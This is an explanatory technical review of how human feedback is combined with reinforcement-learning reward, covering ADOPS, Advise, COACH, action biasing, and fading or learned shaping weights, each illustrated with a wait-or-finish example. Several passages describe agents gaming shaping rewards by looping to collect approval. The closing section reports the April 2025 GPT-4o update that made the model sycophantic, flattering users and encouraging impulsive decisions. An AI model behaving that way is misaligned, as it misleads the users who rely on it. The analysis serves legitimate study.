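Generalized reward matching cancels every bonus in the long run, including harmless ones. In the wait-or-finish problem, a bonus of 0.05 for waiting does not change the best policy, but the method would still subtract it later. The 2025 paper introduces action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which alters a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions look best.

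ADOPS keeps two sets of estimates for the agent's current policy. V(s) and Q(s, a) count only the task reward, and W(s) counts only the added reward still to come. After each action, the software calculates a limit:

limit = V(s) − Q(s, a) + W(s) − γW(s′)

The first two terms are the task return the agent loses by taking this action instead of following its policy, and the last two are the future bonuses it gives up. If the action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy, the software cuts any bonus above the limit to just below it. If the action is at least as good, the software raises any bonus below the limit to the limit.

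For an agent that always finishes, V is 1, Q for waiting is 0.9 and W is 0, so the limit on the bonus for waiting is 0.1, which is the action gap. ADOPS therefore cuts a bonus of 0.2 to just under 0.1 and leaves a bonus of 0.05 unchanged.

An agent that already waits every time is harder to correct. With a bonus of 0.2, its V is 0 and its W is 2.0. The limit for finishing is then 0 − 1 + 2.0 − 0 = 1, so the software adds 1 to the reward for finishing. Finishing is then worth 2.0, the same as waiting forever, so the agent has no reason to switch. The proof rules out such cases by assuming that training never settles on a policy if changing one action would be at least as good under the old policy and strictly better under the new one. This is reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring, because once it sometimes finishes, waiting becomes worse than its average behavior and the software starts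 to cut the bonus for waiting.

ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions. But it needs good estimates of the task return, which are hardest to get early in training, when an agent most needs help. The researchers therefore tried a version that starts with the raw bonus and phases in the correction.

They tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge with a standard novelty bonus, mostly with 20 runs per method. Generalized reward matching scored significantly lower than the unaltered bonus. All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average, and the version that phased in the correction was significantly better (p = 0.038). A method labeled PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as its bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. However, this method faded the reward itself and left the bonus in the value estimates until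 the halfway point, so the experiment didn't test Behboudian and colleagues' method.

ADOPS, like PIES, keeps separate task estimates that contain no added reward, so a designer can use them to predict how well the agent will do at the task. With a human trainer, W would have to track reactions that change. If W lagged behind, the software would calculate the wrong limits and could let a misleading bonus through.

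### The missing tests with people

The experiments on all four methods used advice from a fixed rule or bonuses calculated by software, rather than live human feedback. In their 2015 paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues left inconsistent human advice to future work because it is less clear that the second table would converge with such advice.

The closest thing to a test with people is a conference demonstration from the same year, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise an agent while it learned to play Mario, using a new potential-based framework for live feedback, and compared it with an agent that had no advice. The framework was probably dynamic potential-based advice. If so, it had the flaw that Behboudian and colleagues later found, and a better score than the unadvised agent's would not show that the best policy had survived.

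## Using feedback to choose actions instead of changing the reward

Policy invariant explicit shaping, like several other designs, keeps human reward out of the value estimates and uses it only when the agent picks an action. This protects the estimates because the Q-learning target doesn't depend on why the agent took an action. In the wait-or-finish problem, the target is the same whether the agent waited by chance or because a trainer approves of waiting. It also stays the same if the trainer loses interest, leaves the room or reacts to the agent.

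### What correct values still require

The feedback still affects which entries the agent updates, so it can stop the agent from exploring enough. Suppose both entries start at 0 and the trainer gets the agent to wait every time. Each wait earns 0 and leads back to a state with an estimated value of 0, so both entries stay at 0 even though no human reward has entered the table. The true values are 0.9 for waiting and 1 for finishing. If the trainer gets the agent to finish every time instead, the policy is right and the entry for finishing converges to 1, but the entry for waiting stays at 0.

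The learning algorithm must also be able to learn the best policy's returns when human feedback influences the agent's actions. Q-learning can do this, but Sarsa's target uses the action the agent takes next, so its estimates depend on how the feedback changes the agent's behavior. If feedback makes the agent wait on half its turns, Sarsa's estimate x for waiting satisfies x = 0.9 × (0.5x + 0.5), which gives 0.82. If the agent waits on 90% of its turns, the estimate is 0.47. Both are true returns for an agent that keeps waiting that often, but not for the best policy.

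Finally, the trainer's influence on action choice has to end, or at least become too weak to matter. As with policy invariant explicit shaping, an agent whose value table is already correct keeps waiting for as long as the trainer's approval outweighs the action gap. The agent then behaves wrongly despite having correct values, whereas the usual worry about human reward is that it distorts the values.

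### Eight ways to combine approval with reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared using human feedback to choose actions with using it to change the reward or the value estimates. A person first trained a TAMER agent, which produced a fixed model Ĥ(s, a) of the person's approval. A new agent then learned Mountain Car from the environment's reward of −1 per step, with Ĥ as an aid. It used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also updates the values of recently visited states.

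In the table, w and p shrink by 2% after each episode, and c is constant. The ranking uses total reward over 500 episodes for agents whose initial estimates were low.

| Method | How the agent uses Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Chooses the action with the highest Q + wĤ, but updates Q without Ĥ | Best |
| Control sharing | With probability p, takes the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise chooses as usual | Second best |
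| Reward shaping | Trains on R + wĤ | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Q augmentation | Replaces Q with Q + cĤ, both in choosing and in updating | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Initialization | Starts with Q close to cĤ | Small gain, not consistent |
| Potential | Trains on R + c[φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)], where φ(s) is the highest Ĥ in s | Little effect |
| Extra action | Can also choose "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Good with one model of approval, bad with the other |
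| Extra feature | Receives Ĥ as one more input for estimating values | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |

Knox and Stone tested each method with two models of approval, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers. Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models and roughly tied for the best performance in the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than following the model alone. Even with 1,000 episodes instead of 500, SARSA(λ) alone still did worse at the end than nearly all the methods that had beaten it, so their gains were not limited to early learning.

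Action biasing adds the predicted approval for a single action, not a sum of future approval, so praise can't accumulate when the agent repeats an action. In the wait-or-finish problem with approval of 0.2 for waiting, an agent with the true values stops waiting once w falls below 0.5. If w starts at 1, that takes 35 episodes. With policy invariant explicit shaping, the advice value for waiting can grow to 2.0, and the agent would then take 149 episodes to stop waiting on the same schedule.

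With Q augmentation, the sum Q + cĤ can converge to the true values even if c never shrinks, as long as the agent uses the sum everywhere, including on both sides of the update. When values are stored in a table, the sum then behaves exactly like an ordinary estimate that started at cĤ. For example, with c = 1 and an approval of 0.2 for waiting, Q would settle at 0.7, and the sum would equal the true value of 0.9.

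The potential-based method had little effect. Knox and Stone take this as a sign that people's feedback compares the actions in a state and contains little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states. The formula also omits the discount factor γ, so the added rewards cancel exactly only if γ is 1.

High initial estimates removed much of the advice's benefit. Each recommended action looked worse once the agent had tried it, so the agent switched to actions the advice would have ruled out. Initial estimates of about −120, close to what a good policy earns, avoided this.

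The ranking supports using feedback to choose actions, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping all phased out the feedback's influence, while the four worst methods did not. Reward shaping also did well, and when initial value estimates were high, it was the only method that consistently improved final performance. Some of the success may therefore have come from phasing out the feedback rather than from where the feedback entered. Knox and Stone also reported each method at its best setting on one task, and the approval signal could not drift because the model was frozen.

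Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, later found that two similar techniques, action biasing and control sharing, clearly stood out, and that changing the choice of action was consistently more effective than changing the update. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, extended the tests to pole balancing and let people give feedback while the agent was already learning from the environment.

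### Treating praise as evidence

Action biasing still turns "right" and "wrong" into numbers on the same scale as the Q-values, and someone has to choose that scale. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid this by treating each label as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability C, the trainer's *consistency*. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

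probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose C is 0.8 and a trainer has called finishing "right" three times and "wrong" once. Δ is 3 − 1 = 2, so the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. Without labels, the formula gives 50%. Each further "right" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the formula always gives 50%.

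If only one action in each state can be best, labels for the other actions also matter. Advise then weights each action by C^Δ, using that action's own labels, multiplied by (1 − C)^Δ for each other action, using the other action's labels. If waiting has no labels, finishing gets a weight of 0.64 and waiting gets 0.04, which again normalize to 94% and 6%.

The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the results to add up to 1. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number, so it can estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose the policy the agent has learned from its own experience gives finishing a probability of 30% and waiting 70%. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282 and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, so after rescaling, the agent finishes with a probability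 of about 87%.

Advise has no schedule for fading the feedback. It relies on the agent's own policy becoming certain enough to outweigh the labels, and on errors in the labels being independent, which real mistakes often aren't. Suppose a trainer misunderstands the task and calls every wait "right" while the agent's own policy still favors neither waiting nor finishing. With C = 0.8, the probability of finishing is 1/2 on the first step, 1/5 on the second, 1/17 on the third, and so on. It shrinks so quickly that the agent has about a 37% chance of never finishing. Its estimates would then stay wrong for lack of exploration, even though every reward used to update them was correct.

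### Advise in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher that followed hand-written labels of the best action in each state. Pac-Man used a 5 by 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger used a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing and lost 1 for each step. Because Advise assumed a single best action per state, they took 10 points off any other action that was equally good.

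The table shows how much more reward agents with a teacher earned over 300 episodes than agents without one, relative to the maximum possible. Zero means no improvement.

| Game and feedback | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, every step, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Pac-Man, every step, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
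| Pac-Man, 10% of steps, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Pac-Man, 50% of steps, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Frogger, every step, always correct | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Frogger, every step, 55% correct | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Frogger, 10% of steps, always correct | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Frogger, 50% of steps, 80% correct | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

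The column labels in the published table don't match the settings listed under them. The "reduced consistency" columns list settings for rare but correct feedback, and the "reduced frequency" columns list settings for constant but unreliable feedback. The rows above keep the labels and swap the settings, which matches the text and graphs in Griffith and colleagues' paper. The text also describes the column containing −2.87 as the most extreme case of inconsistent feedback.

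Advise did best in six of the eight cases and never fell noticeably below the agents without a teacher. But the comparison favors Advise, because it received the true value of C in each case, while the other methods used settings the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. The researchers acknowledge that different settings might have done better with poor feedback.

With reward shaping, praise could add up as an agent repeated the same moves, so agents could get stuck in endless loops when feedback was rare or unreliable. In Frogger, the researchers therefore had to use a reward of only 1 per label, compared with 100 in Pac-Man, where the agent would move back and forth between neighboring squares until the ghost came close and drove it away.

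The other methods' settings also depend on the size of the task. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labeled states, these methods had almost no effect because their influence faded long before the agents had learned to play. Advise still helped. Setting C too low wasted good feedback. When 80% of the labels were correct, agents with C set to 0.55 learned little faster than they did without feedback. Setting C to 1 happened to help in these games, but it is risky in general because a single mistaken "wrong" reduces an action's probability to zero until a "right" cancels it.

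### Advise with real people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 26 volunteers. Each watched recorded games of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then trained Q-learning agents on each person's labels for 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. The table shows the average score over those games.

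| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Feedback from people worked better than feedback from the simulated teacher, which the researchers had not expected. The simulated teacher was based on only one winning policy, so it marked down other ways to win that people accepted.

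People stayed silent about 30% of the time. Agents did better when the software counted silence as approval, even for people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. This result may not reflect what people meant by silence. The recorded actions were better than random ones, so even a data set with every action marked as approved was more useful than one with every action marked as disapproved.

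The labels' weight was never reduced over time in this experiment, but Cederborg and colleagues report that Q-learning always found an optimal policy on these boards. This is probably because the agents' own value estimates soon outweighed a few labels. The agents chose actions with probabilities that depended exponentially on their Q-values, so a difference of 15 points between two actions gave odds of about 22,000 to 1, and winning was worth 500 points. Five net "right" labels with C = 0.7 give odds of only 69 to 1.

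The study provides little evidence about how feedback changes during training, because people labeled recordings before the agents started learning and so could not react to the agents or tire over a long training run. Advise assumes that a label depends on the action, not on how well the agent is currently doing. This conflicts with the evidence that people judge the same step differently depending on what the agent did before.

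### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for trainers who do react in this way. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, starts from the actor-critic methods in which one component chooses actions and another judges them. The judging component normally supplies an estimate of each action's advantage. COACH removes it and uses the person's feedback f in its place:

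θ ← θ + α f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction given by the fraction makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, and blame moves it in the opposite direction.

In the wait-or-finish problem, praise for finishing and blame for waiting both make finishing more likely. As the agent improves, the advantage of finishing shrinks, and a trainer whose feedback tracks that advantage gives less praise. This would lower the estimate for finishing in a Q-learning agent that counts praise as reward, but COACH does not change its policy when it receives no feedback.

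COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for an action equals its value under the current policy minus any amount that is the same for every action in that state. A trainer could therefore add 0.2 to every judgment without breaking this condition. The extra praise would push the policy both towards finishing and towards waiting, and these effects would cancel on average. Adding the same 0.2 to a Q-learning agent's reward makes it wait forever.

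COACH does not use the environment's reward and keeps no value estimates, so it can't be used to predict returns. MacGlashan and colleagues think adding environment reward would be straightforward, but they did not test this.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviors but failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from parts.

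TAMER also lost behavior it had already learned. The trainer gave the agent many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the agent correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove off. TAMER treats each reward as a measurement of a fixed quantity, so a single small reward after a burst of large ones lowered its prediction for staying. With COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

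### An objection to COACH and a repair

To handle delayed feedback, the version of COACH on the robot also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that lets one button press change the probabilities of several of them. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) object in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH ignores the discount factor γ. It gives an update at step 10 of an episode as much weight as one at step 0, as if γ were 1.

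Their example has two routes from a starting state. The left one gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the right one gives 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth 9 and going right 10, but an agent that ignores discounting still goes left.

The repaired algorithm, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and lets the trace build up without fading:

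e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

Shah and colleagues analyze three kinds of feedback: the reward for a single step, a label of 1 for the action the trainer wants and 0 for any other, and the advantage. With single-step reward, the expected update is the same as in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that raises the expected discounted return. With advantages, the trace also applies feedback on later actions to earlier ones, but advantages average to zero under the current policy, so only the feedback on the action itself affects the expected update. In both cases E-COACH converges, though possibly to a local optimum or a saddle point. They agree that the original COACH should also converge when the feedback is the advantage, so their objection matters mainly for the other two kinds.

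The proof for labels of 1 and 0 assumes that the task never ends. An agent that always chooses correctly then collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and no other policy can match that. If the task ends at the goal, the agent stops receiving labels once it gets there. Suppose the corridor robot can step backward as well as forward. At C, docking earns a single 1. Stepping back and forth earns 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of about 4.7 with γ = 0.9. E-COACH adds up feedback over time, so it can learn to keep stepping back and forth instead of docking.

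The repair also makes COACH more vulnerable to generous trainers. If a trainer in the wait-or-finish problem gives feedback equal to the advantage plus 0.2 on every step, the unfading trace credits each wait with all the praise that follows it, and the updates favor waiting. This happens whenever the added amount is above about 0.11. COACH without a trace would not have this problem.

In a simulation on a 10 by 10 grid, Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH and ordinary Q-learning both earned high reward with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did poorly with single-step reward and, to some extent, with advantages. They have no proof that Q-learning converges when its reward is the advantage, because the policy and the reward keep changing each other. They suggest that carefully decreasing the step size might stabilize it. If it converges in the wait-or-finish problem, it learns values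 of 0 for finishing and −0.1 for waiting, which rank the two actions correctly but are not their true returns.

### Neural networks

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) apply action biasing to deep learning. One neural network learns Q-values from the environment's reward, another learns to predict human feedback, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two outputs. The weight on the predicted feedback halves about every 6,900 steps.

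The DQN-TAMER experiments used a simulated trainer who gave +1 for moving closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, in a small maze and a taxi-driving game. Adding this feedback to the reward sped up learning in the maze when the feedback was immediate, but the benefit disappeared when most of it came one or two steps late. DQN-TAMER did better than reward shaping, plain DQN and a deep version of TAMER. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, DQN-TAMER kept improving, while the deep TAMER agent, which learned only from feedback, stagnated.

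Bad feedback can still hurt performance during training even when it is kept out of the update. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, compared DQN-TAMER with a neural-network version of Advise on a simulated robot arm. They tried 100 random settings for each method, because people who train a robot can rarely tune the settings first. With perfect feedback, the Advise version scored 16% higher than plain DQN over all of training, and DQN-TAMER scored 5% higher, which was not a significant difference. When only 60% of the feedback was correct, DQN-TAMER scored 6% lower than DQN, a significant loss. The Advise version, which was given the feedback's reliability, scored 2% lower, which was not significant.

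These experiments all measured behavior, usually as reward earned, and none compared value estimates with true returns. Knox and Stone came closest when they tracked Q-values through the first few episodes, but they did so to learn why high initial estimates led to poor play. The case that the learned values converge to the true returns therefore rests on the convergence theorem, which covers tabular Q-learning but not SARSA(λ) in Mountain Car or the neural networks. A direct test would be easy in a game as small as the 5 by 5 Pac-Man, where a computer can calculate the true value of every action.

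## Fading or learning the weight of the human signal

Designers can also leave human reward in the sum and limit how much it counts:

training reward = R + wH

With a weight w of 1, this is ordinary reward shaping. With a weight of 0, the agent learns from the environment alone.

### Fixed schedules

The simplest design lowers the weight w to zero during training. In the wait-or-finish problem, the trainer gives 0.2 for each wait, and γ = 0.9. While w is above 0.5, the weighted bonus is larger than the action gap of 0.1, and the correct value of waiting under the combined reward is 2w. Below 0.5, the agent should finish, and the correct value of waiting is 0.9 + 0.2w. The best policy is right again once w falls below 0.5, but the values match the true returns only when w reaches zero.

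As the human signal fades, the agent's estimates can move toward the environment's true returns only if its step sizes are still large enough. Watkins and Dayan's conditions guarantee this in the long run, because the remaining step sizes still sum to infinity after any finite stretch of training. But real training runs end, and an agent with shrinking steps corrects for old praise very slowly. A schedule that reaches zero late in training can therefore leave some of the effect of that praise in the final estimates.

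The agent also has to keep exploring, especially if the trainer gave mistaken blame. Mistaken praise wears off eventually because the agent keeps taking the praised action and finds that it no longer earns the extra reward. Blame makes the agent avoid the action, so it gets no new evidence. Suppose a trainer subtracts 1.5 from the reward each time the agent finishes. Finishing is then worth −0.5 and waiting forever is worth 0, so the agent waits. After w falls to zero, each wait still earns 0 and the entry for finishing stays at −0.5, so without exploration the agent never finishes again. With a step size of 0.5, a single exploratory finish raises the entry to 0.25, and the agent goes back to finishing.

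Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the weight of the human signal on a fixed schedule, with simulated and real trainers. The weight started at 1 and fell by 1/30,000 after each of 30,000 episodes of Pac-Man and by 1/2,000 after each of 2,000 episodes of Cart-Pole. It reached zero only as training ended, so the results don't show how the agents would have done afterwards.

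The simulated trainer gave +10 for the action it considered best and −10 for any other, although balancing the pole earned only +1 per step. When the trainer gave feedback on every step of Cart-Pole and was right half the time, agents with reward shaping did far worse than ordinary Q-learning. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so the human reward averaged zero for each and was pure noise. At 51% correct, it averaged +0.2 for the right action and −0.2 for the wrong one, and reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning. The noise was almost as large as before, so the improvement came either from this small difference in average reward or from luck over 20 runs. Raising the reward from 10 to 100 made reward shaping much worse even though the trainer made few mistakes, so fading didn't remove the need to choose a sensible starting size.

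### Fading a potential without breaking it

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even if its weight, w, never fades. However, the learned values are too low by w times the potential, so fading w to zero removes this error.

The obvious way to do this is to multiply the shaping reward by the current weight:

w(k) × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

This breaks the guarantee if the weight changes during an episode. The agent gains a state's potential at one weight when it arrives and loses it at a lower weight when it leaves. It keeps the difference, a bonus of [w(k) − w(k+1)] × Φ(s′), so it is rewarded for spending time in states with high potential while the weight is falling.

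Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials supplies the repair. If the weighted potential w(k)Φ(s) counts as the potential at step k, the correct shaping reward is

γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

For example, let the start state in the wait-or-finish problem have a potential of 5 and the end a potential of 0, and let the weight fall from 1 to 0.9 after the first step:

| Reward | Finish at once | Wait once, then finish |
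|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weight times the usual shaping reward | −4 | −3.65 |
| Repaired form | −4 | −4.1 |

Waiting looks better by 0.35 with simple multiplication, but worse by 0.1, the true action gap, with the repaired form. A slower schedule shrinks the unwanted bonus, to about 0.0045 if the weight falls by 0.001 per step. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids the problem because each episode uses a fixed potential.

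### Fading where evidence has accumulated

A fixed schedule treats all feedback alike, including feedback about actions the agent has hardly tried. Marom and Rosman, in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the advice fade separately for each transition, meaning each combination of a state, an action and the next state. Before training, someone states what reward they expect from a transition, μ₀, and how many observations that opinion should be worth, λ. If the environment's reward for the transition is always μ, then after n visits the agent receives

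[λ/(λ + n)] × μ₀ + [n/(λ + n)] × μ

This is R + wH with H equal to μ₀ − μ and w equal to λ/(λ + n). Suppose someone expects a reward of 0.2 for waiting (μ₀), and this opinion counts as 100 observations (λ). The true reward (μ) is 0, so the agent receives 0.1 per wait after 100 waits and 0.02 after 900. An action the agent has never tried keeps its full prior no matter how long training lasts.

Marom and Rosman prove that Q-learning with these rewards still leads to the best policy for the original task. Besides the usual conditions, the proof requires that the prior allow the true reward distribution. If the prior rules it out, no amount of evidence can correct this, and the guarantee is lost. Their setting also avoids one of the main difficulties with live feedback, because a person who gives an opinion once, before training, can't change their standards halfway through.

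A test of the method used a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to jump over a cliff. Four out of five jumps failed and sent it back to the start. With well-chosen priors, agents found the best policy almost immediately, while potential-based shaping took about 50 episodes and plain Q-learning took about 700.

With strong priors that faded slowly (expected rewards of ±100 that counted as 10,000 observations), the agents again learned quickly, but after about 500 episodes they started stepping to and from the cliff edge, possibly because the priors faded separately. A step towards the edge initially added 100 and a step away subtracted 100, but once the blame had faded further than the praise, a round trip gave a net positive reward. Fading good advice could also cause a temporary setback. With milder priors, some agents got worse between episodes 150 and 200, when the encouragement to jump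 had worn off and the failed jumps began to dominate. They explored elsewhere for a while before returning to the best route.

Marom and Rosman compared fading with constant bonuses in backgammon. They trained neural networks for 50,000 games each and measured the share of points each won against a standard network with the same amount of training. One set of beginner's strategies, given as priors that faded, produced a network that won 60% of the points. A network that received the same rewards at full strength throughout never reached 50%. With a simpler set of strategies, constant rewards helped more at first, but that network never won more than 35%, while the one with fading rewards roughly matched the standard network. Fading eventually did better in both comparisons, although they trained only one network of each kind and the convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks.

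### Adding reward only when a model is confident

*FRESH* makes the weight depend on a model's confidence instead. A person watches recordings of the agent's play and marks actions and states as good or bad. A neural network with ten outputs for actions and ten for states learns to predict these judgments. Each output trains on a different random sample of the judgments. If the action outputs largely agree and the agent takes the action they favor, the agent receives an extra 0.2. If the state outputs agree that the next state is good, it receives an extra 0.1. If neither condition holds, it receives only the environment's reward.

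In the Atari game Bowling, agents trained this way scored 187 on average, about 21% more than a human expert, while a standard deep learning agent scored 70.5. In Skiing they matched the expert. With one output instead of ten, the average Bowling score fell below the expert's.

However, the confidence test was lenient. With the best settings, about 97% of the predictions about actions and 85% of those about states passed. For actions, the software measures disagreement by the spread of the action numbers, with a limit of 1. If half the outputs are action 1 and half are action 2, the spread is about 0.53, so the prediction still passes.

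Confidence is also the wrong measure for convergence, because a model can be certain that a person would approve of an action even if the person is wrong to approve or no longer does. As more judgments come in, the outputs should agree more often, so human reward may be added more often late in training instead of fading. *FRESH* mentions that 0.2 and 0.1 could shrink over time, but keeps them constant because this worked well. The agent's values therefore included human reward to the end. *FRESH* also needed a penalty for standing nearly still, because agents could get stuck collecting approval in one place.

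### Learning the weight from results

If the environment's reward is the final standard, software can use it to judge the human signal. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give each state and action its own weight, z(s, a), and train in two loops:

- The inner loop improves the policy using R + zH.
- The outer loop measures how much environment reward the resulting policy earns and adjusts z to increase it.

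It is difficult to work out how a small change in z would affect the policy. In the wait-or-finish problem with a bonus of 0.2, an agent that always takes the better action earns a true return of 0 for any weight above 0.5. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.99 would not improve the return, so an outer loop would have no basis for lowering it further. Hu and colleagues use policies that choose actions probabilistically, so the return changes gradually, but the change may still be tiny.

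They propose three approximations. The first gives the policy the weights as an extra input, so that the software can directly calculate how the policy's choices respond to them. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update. The third also traces it through all earlier updates, which in its basic form requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy and weight parameters.

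They then tested these methods with deliberately harmful shaping. In a version of Cart-Pole with continuous actions, agents lost 0.1 reward whenever they pushed the cart in a way that straightened the pole. Agents that received this penalty directly never learned to balance for long, and neither did agents with Harutyunyan and colleagues' dynamic advice. Two of the methods with learned weights balanced the pole for about 180 of 200 steps, close to what agents achieved without shaping, and the third reached 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the harmful penalty into a useful reward.

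A single learned weight for the whole task did even better than separate weights when the shaping was entirely good or entirely bad. Separate weights did better when the feedback was half helpful and half harmful, depending on which way the pole leaned. The mixed case matters because human trainers are often reliable in only some situations.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop adjust more: the weight of the added reward, the weight of the environment's reward, an extra reward term of its own and the discount factor. It prefers low discount factors, which favors rewards that show immediately whether an action was good. To find the effect of a change, it assumes that the inner loop has finished learning and calculates how the finished policy would shift. The table shows average scores, with maximums of 500 in Cart-Pole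 and about 1 in Mountain Car:

| Use of the added reward | Cart-Pole, good advice | Cart-Pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, reward for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Learned weights did little harm when the advice was good and prevented a collapse when it was bad. The last row isn't a fair test of potential-based shaping, because the advice was about actions and Gupta and colleagues apparently left out the correction to action choice that action-based potentials need. Without that correction, two praised actions in a row produce a small penalty, which explains why good advice failed and bad advice succeeded.

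In a small grid, agents received 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that re-enters the center on every second step collects a discounted reward of about 263, which is more than it would get by going to the goal. The outer loop learned a negative weight for the central square, and the agent went to the goal.

These methods protect the policy but not the value estimates. Once the weight for waiting is below 0.5, the agent finishes, and lowering the weight further doesn't improve the outer loop's objective. With a weight of 0.4, the learned value of waiting is still 0.98 instead of the true 0.9. Gupta and colleagues' method can move the values much further from the true returns, because it also changes the discount factor and the weight of the environment's own reward.

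The outer loop also needs environment reward to learn from. If the agent almost never reaches the goal, there is little evidence of whether the feedback helped, and scarce reward is usually why designers ask for feedback. The outer loop also takes computing time, because each adjustment of the weights requires more training of the policy. With Gupta and colleagues' shortcut, the time and memory needed for an adjustment grow in proportion to the number of parameters. In an alternative that stores every inner update, they also grow with the number of those updates.

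Yu and colleagues use an outer loop that needs less computation. Before each episode, it chooses among reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing instead of learning a weight, and it favors methods that have recently earned more environment reward. In one test, the researchers added plain Q-learning to the list and made the other four methods give wrong guidance from episode 200 onwards. The outer loop adapted to the resulting drop in reward. In another test, ten volunteers trained agents five times each. The outer loop did better than any of the four methods alone in Pac-Man, but in Cart-Pole all the methods were only slightly better than Q-learning. Hu and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues used feedback from fixed formulas, so their outer loops never had to adjust to a trainer whose standards were changing.

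### When users' ratings entered ChatGPT's reward

The balance between reward signals seems to have gone wrong in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

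OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the models' behavior. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

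The wait-or-finish problem shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Two bonuses for waiting, of 0.06 each, are individually below the action gap of 0.1, so an agent that receives either one still finishes. With both, waiting forever is worth 1.2 and the agent never finishes. The reward for finishing can therefore lose its influence without being reduced, because the other rewards have grown.

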